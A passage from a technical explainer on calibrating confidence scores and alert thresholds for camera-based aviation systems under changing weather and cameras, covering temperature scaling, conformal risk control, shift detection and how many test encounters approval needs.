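When contrast and noise are both halved, the network is exactly as accurate as in clear conditions, but the alert sounds on nearly half of all frames, which would give the crew good reason to stop trusting it. When noise is 1.5 times larger, the network makes more than twice as many errors, yet the share of frames that trigger the alert rises only from 21% to 24%. Of the outputs the crew are told to trust, 8.9% are now wrong, up from 1.6%. A team that monitored only how often the alert sounded would investigate the first change, even though accuracy was unaffected, and could easily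 overlook the increase in errors in the second.

Rabanser and Papernot measured how well low confidence picks out errors as images change. They compared each classifier with an ideal system that accepts all of the classifier's correct outputs before any wrong ones. The gap between the two grew with the severity of corruption on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted small photographs. It also grew on Camelyon17, where they tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital system that was not in its training data. They concluded that abstaining no longer separates the easy inputs from the hard ones. By the same measure, the gap in the clear row of the table is 1.6 percentage points. The alert accepts 79% of frames in that row, and the ideal system would make no errors on that many, so the gap is the alert's error rate on accepted frames. With contrast halved, the gap is 12 points.

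The gap can widen without the confidence scores becoming worse at ranking frames. At half contrast, the one-feature network still ranks its outputs in the best possible order, but the images no longer contain enough information to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. A better camera might help in that case, but a better confidence score would not. In other cases, the scores can be improved. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that its training method raised the AUC for identifying errors by 13% on defocused CIFAR-10 images.

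In one experiment, a fixed threshold still worked as intended after conditions changed. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, then cut the number of video frames from about 18 to 6. With the confidence threshold fixed at 0.71, the share of questions with an accepted answer fell from 64% to 54%, but the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%.

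Ortiz nevertheless concludes that the model does not recognise when it lacks evidence, because its median confidence stayed at 0.9 when it was given only a third of the frames. This test is too strict, because calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell by only 3.8 percentage points, and its average stated confidence fell by 2.8.

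A second experiment supports his conclusion better. Ortiz gave the model six frames from only the first half of each video and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points, but confidence fell by just 1.0. The error rate at a fixed threshold can therefore hold steady under one loss of information but be at risk of rising under another.

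Raising the threshold can increase the error rate among accepted outputs when unfamiliar kinds of object appear. Liang and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with photographs of objects that belonged to none of the classifier's classes. As they raised the threshold on softmax confidence, the error rate among accepted outputs stopped falling and, near the top of the confidence range, climbed almost to the rate with no threshold. The few outputs still accepted included many for unfamiliar objects, to which the classifier had assigned extremely high confidence. Scores based on the gap between the two largest logits did not have this problem.

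Another option is a separate detector for unfamiliar images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared such detectors with softmax confidence on a range of more realistic image changes that kept the classes the same. Softmax confidence was generally better at identifying the classifier's errors. Replacing a low-confidence alert with an alert for unfamiliar images could therefore make the system worse at catching errors in haze or at dusk.

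## Ways to correct the confidence or the threshold

Labelled images from the new conditions give the most reliable correction. Without labels, a team can calibrate on artificially degraded images, use unlabelled images from the new conditions, or apply a correction that needs no new data. These methods have often reduced calibration error on public benchmarks, but each relies on an assumption about how conditions change, and a team cannot verify that assumption with unlabelled images alone.

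### With labelled images from the new conditions

The simplest correction is to refit the temperature. In the earlier example, a two-class network reported a confidence of 0.98 on each of 100 frames and was right on 90, which gave a temperature of 1.77. If the network is right on only 75 of 100 hazy frames at the same confidence, the new temperature is the log-odds of 0.98 divided by the log-odds of 0.75, or 3.89/1.10 = 3.5.

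A small sample leaves the new temperature uncertain. With 100 independent frames, the 95% interval for the network's accuracy is 66.5% to 83.5%, which corresponds to temperatures from 5.7 down to 2.4. With 1,000 independent frames, the temperature range narrows to 4.1 down to 3.1. Neighbouring frames from one approach are correlated, so they reduce the uncertainty much less than the same number of independent frames would.

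Under the cost rule, the team can keep its alert threshold of 0.1 and apply it to the corrected scores. Under an operating-point rule, the team chooses a new threshold for each condition, using labelled images from that condition. Both approaches require the aircraft's system to identify the current condition.

Recognising the weather in flight is difficult. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that its camera-only weather estimators could not isolate fog. Attempts to choose a threshold for each image from its pixels, the pattern of its scores or the detector's internal features also failed tests that the project had set in advance.

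Errors in recognising the weather reduce the benefit of separate thresholds. Suppose the miss rate in haze is 24% with the clear-air threshold and 5% with the haze threshold. If the system mistakes 30% of hazy approaches for clear ones, the overall miss rate in haze is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 24% = 10.7%. A cautious team could use the lowest threshold for any condition the aircraft might be in, but that would add false alerts, possibly a great many at night.

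### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) provides a way to choose a threshold so that the expected loss stays within a budget. For an object detector, the loss on an image can be the share of its real objects that get no box scoring at least $\tau$. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* sets the threshold for each kind of weather as

$$\hat{\tau} = \max\left\{\tau : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

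Here $n$ is the number of calibration images, $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is their average loss and $\alpha$ is the budget. The method picks the highest threshold that qualifies, because a higher threshold gives fewer false alerts.

With 99 calibration images, the left side is the sum of the 99 losses, plus 1, divided by 100. An image with four aircraft, one of which the detector misses, adds 0.25 to the sum. Invented results might look like this:

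| Threshold | Sum of the 99 losses | Left side of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14.0 | 0.150 |
| 0.30 | 6.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.035 |

For a budget of 5%, the team would choose the threshold of 0.20 from these four. If each image holds one aircraft, the team can simply sort the 99 scores and set the threshold at the fifth lowest, which leaves four misses. With these 99 images, a budget of 1% would allow no misses, and no threshold could meet a smaller budget. A budget of 0.1% needs at least 999 images.

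The proof treats the next image as the 100th member of the set. Let $\tau'$ be the highest threshold at which the average loss over all 100 images stays within 5%. Nobody can compute $\tau'$ in advance, because it depends on the unseen image. But the team's threshold is never higher than $\tau'$, because the formula sets the loss on that image to 1, the worst possible value.

Suppose the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The unseen image is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at $\tau'$ is the average over the set, which is at most 5%. The team's threshold is no higher than $\tau'$, and lowering a threshold never adds misses, so the expected loss at the team's threshold is also at most 5%.

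The theorem also requires the loss on every image to be within the budget at the most permissive setting. A detector that misses some aircraft at every threshold violates this condition. A team can meet the condition by adding a setting that always alerts, but a system that had to use that setting would be useless in practice.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new image. The guarantee is therefore an average over possible calibration sets, as it is in the work of Luo and colleagues. If each image contains one aircraft and the allowed average miss rate is 5%, about one in twenty calibration sets of 99 images gives a true miss rate above 9%, so the team still needs to test its chosen threshold separately.

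The method has worked well when its conditions hold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a test on COCO photographs in which the method, given a budget of 10% missed objects, missed an average of 9.96% over 1,000 random splits of the data. However, the budget does not limit false alerts. In a study of lung scans that the preprint also reviews, the same kind of threshold produced 2.25 false alerts per scan for nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, and 118 per scan for a set of nodules with less agreement among radiologists.

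### When images are not exchangeable

If all 99 calibration images show clear air and the next one shows haze, the images are not exchangeable, because the hazy one can only come last. The formula still produces a threshold, but the 5% budget no longer bounds the miss rate in haze. The same problem arises in constant weather if the 99 images come from only three approaches, because a frame from a fourth approach will differ from all of them more than they differ from one another.

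The theory does cover arbitrary shifts, but with a weaker guarantee. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, the guaranteed limit rises by the largest possible loss times a sum of total-variation distances between the calibration and test distributions. The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If clear and hazy images are always distinguishable, this distance is 1, and the guarantee holds even if the system misses everything.

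*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method by giving more weight to calibration examples that should resemble the next case, such as recent ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* summarises one test on artificial time series with sudden changes and a budget of 20%, in which weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% with the standard method to 19.6%. The preprint also notes that the distances in the guarantee are unknown in practice, so the choice of weights is a guess. Weighting is even harder for an aircraft entering haze, because the recent frames have no labels and weights can only help if some labelled examples resemble the new conditions.

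Another extension still assumes exchangeable data but controls the loss within each group, such as each kind of weather. The preprint also reviews a test of this method on medical images of polyps, where it found 90.6% of the target area against a goal of 90%, with a precision of 0.457, up from 0.395 with the standard method. The method needs a group label for each image, so, like separate thresholds, it depends on recognising the weather.

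### Conformal boxes for runways

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to runway detection. The method widens the detector's boxes but does not change its confidence threshold. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Airbus.

The box matters because a landing system crops the image to it before looking for the runway corners. If the crop cuts off part of the runway, the system may lose corners, and the estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable with fewer than three. Zouzou and colleagues widen each box in three steps:

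1. On calibration images, measure how far each side of the predicted box falls short of the true runway box.
2. For each side, find a margin that would have been large enough in all but a share $\alpha/4$ of cases, with a small correction for sample size.
3. In service, move each side outwards by its margin.

If each side of the box fails in at most a share $\alpha/4$ of cases, the whole box fails in at most a share $\alpha$. One version of the method uses margins in pixels, and another scales them with the size of the box.

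The tests used two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on LARD images that included some real photographs. The target was to enclose at least 70% of runways completely. The four combinations of detector and margin type enclosed between 73.9% and 77.1%, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels. The results probably exceeded the target because allowing for four separate failures is conservative.

Before widening, both detectors scored 97% to 98% on the usual measure, mean average precision. When Zouzou and colleagues also required each box to contain the whole runway, the score was about 1%. Widening the boxes raised this stricter score to between 53% and 57%, a large improvement for a landing system that would not have been visible in the usual measure.

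The 70% target is too low for a landing system, because up to three boxes in ten could cut off an edge. With a 99% target, each side could fail in at most 0.25% of cases, and the method would need at least 399 calibration boxes to give a finite margin. The boxes would also be larger, and Zouzou and colleagues note that a crop needs to fit closely enough to avoid errors when the system resizes it.

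The coverage figures also count only predicted boxes, so a runway that the detector never finds does not lower them. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a related study of railway signals that did count missed objects. Two of the study's three detectors could not meet the budget at any margin, because an image without a detection has no box to widen. Zouzou and colleagues caution that the guarantee relies on calibration data that match the test conditions. Their results therefore don't show how much wider the boxes would need to be in fog.

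### Calibrating on artificially degraded images

A team without labelled images of haze can degrade labelled clear images as a substitute. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) made six versions of a calibration set, one clean and five increasingly pixelated, and fitted a temperature to each. For images from a new condition, their method computes the network's average confidence, finds the calibration set with the closest average, and applies that set's temperature. The method needs unlabelled images from the new condition, but a random sample of 100 worked about as well as the full set.

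A simpler version fits one temperature to all six sets pooled together and needs no images from the new condition. The table gives the ECE of both versions, of temperature scaling on clean images, and of two earlier methods, CPCS and TransCal, which use importance weighting. The first test set contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. The second, Office-Home, contains everyday objects in four visual styles, and its column gives the average over 12 changes of style.

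| Correction | Sketches | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.223 | 0.140 |
| Temperature from clean images | 0.161 | 0.139 |
| Matched degraded set | 0.107 | 0.143 |
| All degraded sets pooled | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| CPCS | 0.388 | 0.139 |
| TransCal | 0.522 | 0.113 |

Matching worked well on the sketches, which look nothing like pixelated photographs. Salvador and colleagues also found that the choice of corruption made little difference. This is encouraging for aviation, since a team may not need to simulate fog accurately.

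On Office-Home, matching gave no improvement on average. In four of the 12 changes of style, it gave the same ECE as the temperature from clean images, presumably because it had selected the clean set. In one of these four cases, the ECE was 0.28. The network's average confidence there must have stayed close to its clean value even though its accuracy had fallen well below that value.

The one-feature model shows how this can happen. With $m = 1.5$, the network's average confidence in clear air is 0.933, which matches its accuracy. If noise becomes 1.5 times larger, accuracy falls to 0.84, but average confidence drops only to 0.926, because noise produces extreme values of $x$ as well as ambiguous ones. If the team had made its degraded sets by lowering contrast, the closest match would be an almost clean set with a temperature near 1, although the correct temperature is 2.25.

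*Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (Zou, Deng and Zheng, 2023) also uses average confidence, but to blend two corrections, one fitted on ordinary validation images and the other on a "hard" set. The hard set is a sample of the same validation images, none of them degraded, with ten that the network gets wrong for each one it gets right.

For temperature scaling, the blend is

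$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{w}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-w}{T_{\text{hard}}}, \qquad w = \frac{\text{average confidence on new images}}{\text{average confidence on validation images}}.$$

Suppose $T_{\text{easy}}$ is 1.25, $T_{\text{hard}}$ is 5, and average confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Then $w$ is 0.75, and $1/T$ is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, so $T$ is about 1.54. On familiar images, $w$ is close to 1, so $T$ stays close to $T_{\text{easy}}$.

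With a 152-layer network, blending reduced the ECE of temperature scaling on the ImageNet sketches from 0.158 to 0.104. On photographs that other researchers had selected because a similar network misclassified them, the ECE fell from 0.426 to 0.381, which leaves the confidence scores almost useless. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that average confidence may be a poor guide to some kinds of shift.

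Blending also helped a more flexible correction, which fits a smooth curve to the scores. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the curve alone raised the ECE from 0.194 to 0.338, so a flexible correction fitted only on clean images can make calibration worse than no correction. With blending, the ECE was 0.127, lower than the 0.161 of a deep ensemble.

A team would have to adapt the method for a two-class alert. Zou and colleagues used nine errors per correct answer for a ten-class network, which matches the accuracy of guessing. With two classes, guessing is right half the time. On a set where the network is right only once in eleven frames, the best correction would reverse its scores. The weight $w$ also cannot fall below 0.5, because a two-class network's confidence is never less than 0.5.

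### Using unlabelled images from the new conditions

Importance weighting makes the labelled development images stand in for the new ones. Each labelled image $x$ receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which is large for images that are more common in the new conditions. The team then fits the temperature to the weighted images. If the chance of a hazard given the image has not changed, and the weights are right, the weighted average loss matches the loss in the new conditions.

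Suppose 10 of 1,000 validation frames are hazy, but half of the frames in service are. Each hazy frame gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each clear frame gets a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is only about 40 frames, and the ten hazy frames carry half the total weight. If one of those ten is an unusual error, it can noticeably change the fitted temperature. If the validation set has no hazy frames, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

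Real systems also have to estimate the weights, usually with a second classifier that learns to tell development images from new ones. CPCS and TransCal both do this. On the sketches, both methods gave a much higher ECE than no correction. Salvador and colleagues attribute such failures to poor weights when the two kinds of image are very different. TransCal had the lowest average ECE on Office-Home, where the networks had already trained on unlabelled images from the new style. That training brings the features of the two styles closer together, which probably made the weights less extreme.

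Dong and colleagues use an expectation consistency loss instead of these weights. It penalises a network during training if images with the same score have a different estimated accuracy in the old and new conditions. This directly applies their condition for calibration to survive a shift. The training uses labelled development images and unlabelled new ones.

They tested it on three collections of digits, training on two and treating the third as the new condition. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives the ECE of a small network.

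| Method | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.273 | 0.619 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.277 | 0.613 |
| TransCal | 0.269 | 0.637 |
| Expectation consistency loss | 0.085 | 0.215 |
| Calibration with labels from the new condition | 0.003 | 0.010 |

The new loss did far better than the other two corrections and changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. But it still left an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy, which is far too large for a fixed alert threshold. With labels, the error on SVHN was about twenty times smaller. If a team can label even a modest number of new images, that is likely a better use of its time than a more elaborate method without labels.

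The loss also changes the network's weights, so the team would have to set its threshold again. Like the condition it comes from, the loss assumes that only the mix of images changes.

### With no data from the new conditions

Some corrections vary the temperature from one input to the next, using only clean calibration data. Chakraborty and colleagues set it as

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b,$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of calibration images with a confidence no higher than that of $x$. The fitted numbers $a$ and $b$ are both positive, so less confident outputs get a higher temperature. This is the correction that did much better than ordinary temperature scaling on CIFAR-100-C. At the highest severity, its ECE of 0.099 was even lower than the 0.156 of a method that had access to samples of each corruption.

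Chakraborty and colleagues explain this by saying that a shift often changes the scale of the confidences but mostly keeps their order. That explanation seems incomplete, because the method ranks each new output against the clean calibration images, not against other new ones. Suppose $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and haze lowers a frame's confidence so that $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The temperature rises from 1.2 to 2.4, even if haze has left the order of the frames unchanged. The method thus corrects more strongly when haze makes the network less confident, but the correction does not change if the network stays just as confident.

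A more flexible version of the formula, with separate slopes for ten ranges of $q$, gave almost the same ECE on clean images but a slightly higher ECE (0.106) on the corrupted images. Extra parameters fitted to clean data seem to capture details that don't apply to corrupted images.

A formula of this kind gives the same result for any two frames with the same logits, so it cannot be correct for both the clear and the half-contrast frames that the one-feature model scores at 0.9. The system needs other information about the conditions to correct both.

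### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs supplies some of that information by checking whether a frame resembles the development data. A common design stores the features the network computes just before the logits for its development images, then measures how far a new frame's features lie from them. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the frame, however confident the network is. The classifier that estimates importance weights could also detect unfamiliar inputs. It separates new images from development images most easily when they are very different, which is when its weights are least useful.

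Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything the network has never seen. The team therefore usually sets the rejection threshold on familiar frames, for instance so that it rejects 1% of them. That threshold can drift in the same way as an alert threshold. Suppose the distance score for familiar frames follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold for 1% rejections is 2.33. Frames with a drone, which the network has never seen, score 3 on average with the same spread. A new camera might then raise or lower every score by 1:

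| Camera | Familiar frames rejected | Drone frames rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 75% |
| New, scores 1 higher | 9% | 95% |
| New, scores 1 lower | 0.04% | 37% |

The crew will notice the extra rejections if scores rise, but not the missed drones if scores fall, as with an offset in a hazard score. The geometric consistency check for runway corners has a similar weakness, because its threshold assumes the predicted deviations are right.

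*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found that softmax confidence was generally better at identifying errors than detectors of unfamiliar inputs, so such a detector is more useful alongside a corrected confidence than as a replacement for it.

### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the accuracy

All the methods without new labels share a limit, because different changes in the world can produce exactly the same images. Suppose a network raises an alert whenever it sees a dark shape in the sky. In the development data, half of the frames contain traffic, and a dark shape appears in 80% of those frames and in 20% of the others. The alert therefore sounds on half of all frames. In service, it sounds on only 30%. At least three explanations fit:

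- Scenes with dark shapes have become less common, but a dark shape is as likely to be traffic as before.
- Traffic has become less common, but it looks the same as before.
- Traffic is as common as before, but haze hides it in more of the frames.

| Explanation | Traffic missed | Alerts that are genuine | Frames classified correctly | Traffic in frames without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer dark shapes | 37% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
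| Less traffic | 20% | 44% | 80% | 5% |
| Haze hides traffic | 60% | 67% | 60% | 43% |

The network receives the same mix of inputs in all three cases, so any method that uses only those inputs must give the same estimate for each. Importance weighting and the expectation consistency loss assume the first case, and a correction for prevalence shift assumes the second. In the third case, both kinds of method will give a wrong answer, and no one can detect the error from the unlabelled data.

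Richer images may show haze, which would make the third explanation more plausible. To estimate the miss rate, the team still has to know how often haze causes this network to miss traffic, which requires either labelled hazy images or the assumption that simulated haze has the same effect as real haze.

Estimates based on the network's own confidence have the same limit. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes estimating the number of false alarms without labels by summing $1 - p$ over the boxes the system keeps, where $p$ is the probability that a box contains a real object. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are calibrated, so it is least reliable after a shift. It also leaves out objects that never received a box, so it cannot give a miss rate.

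A few labels can distinguish between explanations that no number of unlabelled images could. If someone labelled 100 independent frames that had not triggered the alert, they would expect to find traffic in about 20 under the first explanation, 5 under the second and 43 under the third.

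## Testing the threshold before approval and checking it in service

A team should test its frozen threshold separately in each condition the aircraft may meet, using airports, seasons and cameras not used in development. Showing a miss rate below 1% requires testing about 300 independent hazards in each condition with no misses. In service, counts of high and low scores can reveal some changes quickly, but detecting others requires comparing the outputs with what was actually in view. Aviation regulators ask for monitoring and for evidence across operating conditions, but as of late 2026 no binding rule seems to require proof of calibration in each condition.

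### The test plan

The plan starts with a list of the conditions in the operational design domain. For a traffic alert, five kinds of weather (clear, haze, fog, rain and snow) and three of light (day, dusk and night) make 15 combinations before the team adds cameras or regions. A narrower domain needs less testing. AIN (2024) reports that one example in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) AI concept paper is a Daedalean landing system limited to hard-surface runways in daytime visual conditions.

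The team then holds out whole airports, seasons and cameras for testing. A random split of frames would mostly test new views of familiar runways, as in the LARD corner tests. The team holds out seasons because summer flights contain no snow-covered fields or low winter sun, and cameras because detection rates can differ between sensor units of the same type, as they did in the sonar tests.

A team with data from only a few airports can train several networks, leaving a different airport out of each training set, and test each network on the airport left out. This uses the data efficiently, but it tests the training method rather than the final network. The final network's confidence scores will differ from those of the other networks, so the team still needs to test its alert threshold on data from airports not used at any earlier stage.

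Held-out data also become a less reliable test with repeated use. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, allows a team to evaluate several models on the test set, but warns that this must be carefully controlled for the performance guarantees to remain valid. The same applies to thresholds. If the system fails on test flights in fog and the team lowers the threshold until it passes on them, those flights have become development data.

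For each condition, the team reports the miss rate, the false alerts per flight hour and a reliability diagram, all at the frozen threshold. The diagram should show the number of outputs in each bin, because the bins near the threshold may be nearly empty. With 100 independent outputs scored around 0.1, the observed share of real hazards is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 points for 900 outputs.

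Invented results for misses might look like this, with one-sided 95% upper limits:

| Condition | Independent hazards | Missed | Upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 800 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Rain, day | 350 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Dry, dusk | 320 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Rain, dusk | 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| All together | 1,530 | 3 | 0.5% |

For rain at dusk, the data are compatible with a miss rate of over 7%. A team that looked only at the last row would instead conclude that the system easily meets a 1% limit. The team can collect more encounters in rain at dusk or remove those conditions from the operational design domain.

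Separate tests of rain and dusk cannot replace a test of the two together. In the one-feature model with an alert threshold of 0.9, suppose rain makes the noise 1.5 times larger and dusk halves the contrast. Each change alone raises the false alert rate from 1.3% to about 7%, and together they raise it to 16%. The miss rate with both is about half, much the same as with dusk alone. Real rain at dusk may be worse than in the model, because wet surfaces reflect runway and street lights. Simulated images can help a team choose which combinations to test most in flight.

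### How many hazards the test needs

When a system misses none of $n$ independent hazards, the Clopper-Pearson equation for the upper limit $b$ reduces to

$$(1-b)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-b)}.$$

For a limit of 1%, this gives $n$ = 298.1, so the team needs 299 hazards. For small limits, $n$ is close to $3/b$, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 hazards without a miss.

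Zero misses is a harsh requirement, even for a good system. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the system will still probably miss at least one of the 299 hazards and fail. A longer test can allow a few misses:

| Misses allowed | Hazards needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
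| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with 299 hazards, misses one, and only then extends the test to 473, a bad system gets a second chance to pass.

With 15 conditions, the shortest test needs 4,485 hazards in total. That is enough if the team will approve the system only when all 15 conditions pass, because a system with even one bad condition then has at most a 5% chance of approval. If the team will instead approve whichever conditions pass, it needs a longer test, because if the true miss rate were 1% in all 15, at least one would pass by luck more than half the time. Dividing the 5% among the 15 conditions corrects for this, but raises the requirement to 568 hazards per condition, or 8,520 in total.

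False alerts take less time to test because flights with no threat nearby are easy to find. If false alerts occur independently at a rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. Six hours without a false alert are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.5 per hour, the limit in the 2021 AIcrowd contest. Finding 299 aircraft in fog takes much longer, so a team will probably have to stage many of the encounters with a second aircraft.

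### Why frames from one approach are not independent

A camera running at ten frames a second records 300 frames in half a minute. Those frames all come from the same camera and show the same airport, the same weather and perhaps the same intruding aircraft, so a network that succeeds on the first frame will usually succeed on the others.

Suppose a network misses traffic in every frame at one airport in ten, because dark hills there hide the aircraft, and never misses any elsewhere. If all airports are equally common, the true miss rate is 10%. The chance that a test of 300 frames finds no misses depends on where the frames come from:

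| Source of the 300 frames | Chance of no misses |
|---|---|
| One approach at one airport | 90% |
| Ten frames at each of 30 airports | 4% |
| One frame at each of 300 airports | practically zero |

Statisticians allow for partial dependence with the correlation $\rho$ between misses in two frames of the same approach. If a test has $N$ approaches of $K$ frames each, its effective sample size is

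$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NK}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

With 30 approaches of 100 frames and $\rho = 0.2$, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 144 independent ones. Recording 1,000 frames per approach would raise this only to about 149. The effective size can never exceed $N/\rho$, or 150 here, so the team has to fly more approaches to get a larger effective sample.

Approaches to the same airport also resemble each other, so whether they count as separate cases depends on where the aircraft will land. If it will only ever use ten named airports, many separate approaches to those ten can support a miss rate for them. If it may land anywhere, each airport is closer to a single case. If the team holds out 16 airports, as many as the LARD training set covers, and the system works at every one, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the system fails at fewer than 17% of airports. Lowering that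 limit to 1% would take about 300 airports with no failures. Few teams can test at that many, so a claim about any airport has to rest partly on an argument that the tested ones are varied enough.

### What to retest after a change

Changing the camera or software, or even porting the finished network to the aircraft's computer, can move scores across a threshold that has stayed the same. Cima and colleagues call it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational one, and note that the platform affects more than writing and compiling code. For example, a version of the network that stores numbers with fewer digits may turn a score of 0.101 into 0.099, which is below an alert threshold of 0.1.

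The extent of the retest depends on where the change enters the system:

| Change | What it can affect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Every score | Calibration, choice of threshold and the whole test plan |
| Computer or number format | Scores close to the threshold | Recorded flights, run through the old and new versions |
| Image processing or compression | The images, and therefore the scores | The same comparison, starting from unprocessed recordings |
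| Camera, lens or exposure settings | Contrast, noise and apparent object size | New flights in every condition |
| Camera mounting | The position of everything in the image | Alignment, and position errors on approaches to surveyed runways |
| Rule on consecutive detections | Alerts, with no change in the scores | Whole recorded encounters |

Running the same recordings through both software versions is efficient because only the encounters where their alerts differ matter. Suppose the old version gave an alert in 1,000 independent recorded encounters and the new version fails to alert in three of them. The 95% upper limit on the share of lost alerts is 0.8%, so the miss rate has probably risen by less than one percentage point. This result applies only to the conditions in the recordings.

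Old recordings can't show how a new camera or lens would have captured the same scene. The team can instead mount the old and new cameras on one aircraft and compare their alerts on the same encounters. If the new camera shifts the scores, the team has to recalibrate them or choose a new threshold, then test again on flights it did not use for the adjustment.

### Watching the scores without labels

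Once the system is flying, nobody labels its images as they arrive. A monitor can still count how many outputs fall above the threshold and compare that number with the count in normal operation.

Suppose a runway detector normally scores 95% of approach frames above its threshold. A window of 200 frames should then contain about 190 such frames. If the frames are independent, the standard deviation of the count is

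$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 3.1.$$

A count of 180 is therefore about three standard deviations below the mean. The exact chance of 180 or fewer is 0.27%, or one window in 375.

That is strong evidence from a single window, but a monitor checks many. At ten frames a second, a 200-frame window lasts 20 seconds, so the monitor checks 180 windows an hour. It would raise a false alarm about once every two hours of approach flying.

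Dependence between frames makes this much worse. If scores come in runs of 20 nearly identical frames, the window contains only ten independent scores. The standard deviation of the share above the threshold is then 6.9 percentage points, so a drop from 95% to 90% is well within normal variation. A better window takes one frame from each of 200 approaches. An airline with 50 aircraft that each fly four approaches a day would fill such a window daily and learn of a fleet-wide problem within a day or two. The check would not warn a crew during a particular approach.

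The normal share also has to match the conditions. If 85% is normal in haze, a monitor fixed at 95% will raise an alarm on every hazy day. The test plan results give a normal share for each condition, as long as someone records the weather on each flight.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this kind of count into a formal test:

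1. Run the network on an unlabelled sample from the development distribution and sort the outputs by confidence.
2. Choose a target coverage, the share of outputs at or above a threshold.
3. Search the sorted values for a suitable threshold, and calculate a bound that the coverage of new data from the same source will very probably respect.
4. Repeat this for several targets.
5. In service, measure the coverage of each new window and raise an alarm if it violates the bounds systematically.

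The usual alternative to the coverage method compares each window with the whole development sample. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores. The coverage method stores only a few thresholds and bounds, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that it reduces computing time by five orders of magnitude. This reduction could matter on an aircraft with limited computing power.

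The evaluation used ImageNet photographs, three networks and a range of shifts, from simple noise to images deliberately altered to fool a network. Overall, the method detected shifts more reliably than the alternatives across many window sizes. The alternatives included detectors that look for unfamiliar images one at a time, which could miss a change visible only across a group of images. All of these methods detect a change in the inputs, which may not have made the network less accurate.

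### Changes that the count misses

In the one-feature model, extra noise barely changed how often the low-confidence alert sounded, and a count of hazard-score alerts can miss it too. With the alert threshold at 0.9 and noise 1.5 times larger, 200 independent frames give these results:

| | Clear | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with an alert | 79 | 76 |
| Traffic missed | 22% | 30% |
| False alert rate | 1.3% | 6.8% |
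| Frames scored 0.9997 or more | 12 | 21 |

The count drops by only 3 because extra false alerts have replaced most of the lost genuine ones. The standard deviation of the first count is about 7, so nobody would notice the drop. Detecting it at three standard deviations would take about 11,000 independent frames.

The last row shows why a monitor should track scores at several levels. Noise produces more extreme values, so the number of scores very close to 1 rises by about three standard deviations, even though the number above 0.9 barely changes. Tracking the whole distribution might have revealed this change in the first window, but the alert count alone would have missed it.

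Other changes leave every count the same, so no test that uses only the scores can detect them. Suppose the aircraft starts using an airport with a wide taxiway next to the runway. In 40 of the 200 frames, the detector puts its box on the taxiway, with the same scores it would normally give a runway. It still returns about 190 scores above the threshold, spread just as before, but only about 152 of those boxes are now on the runway.

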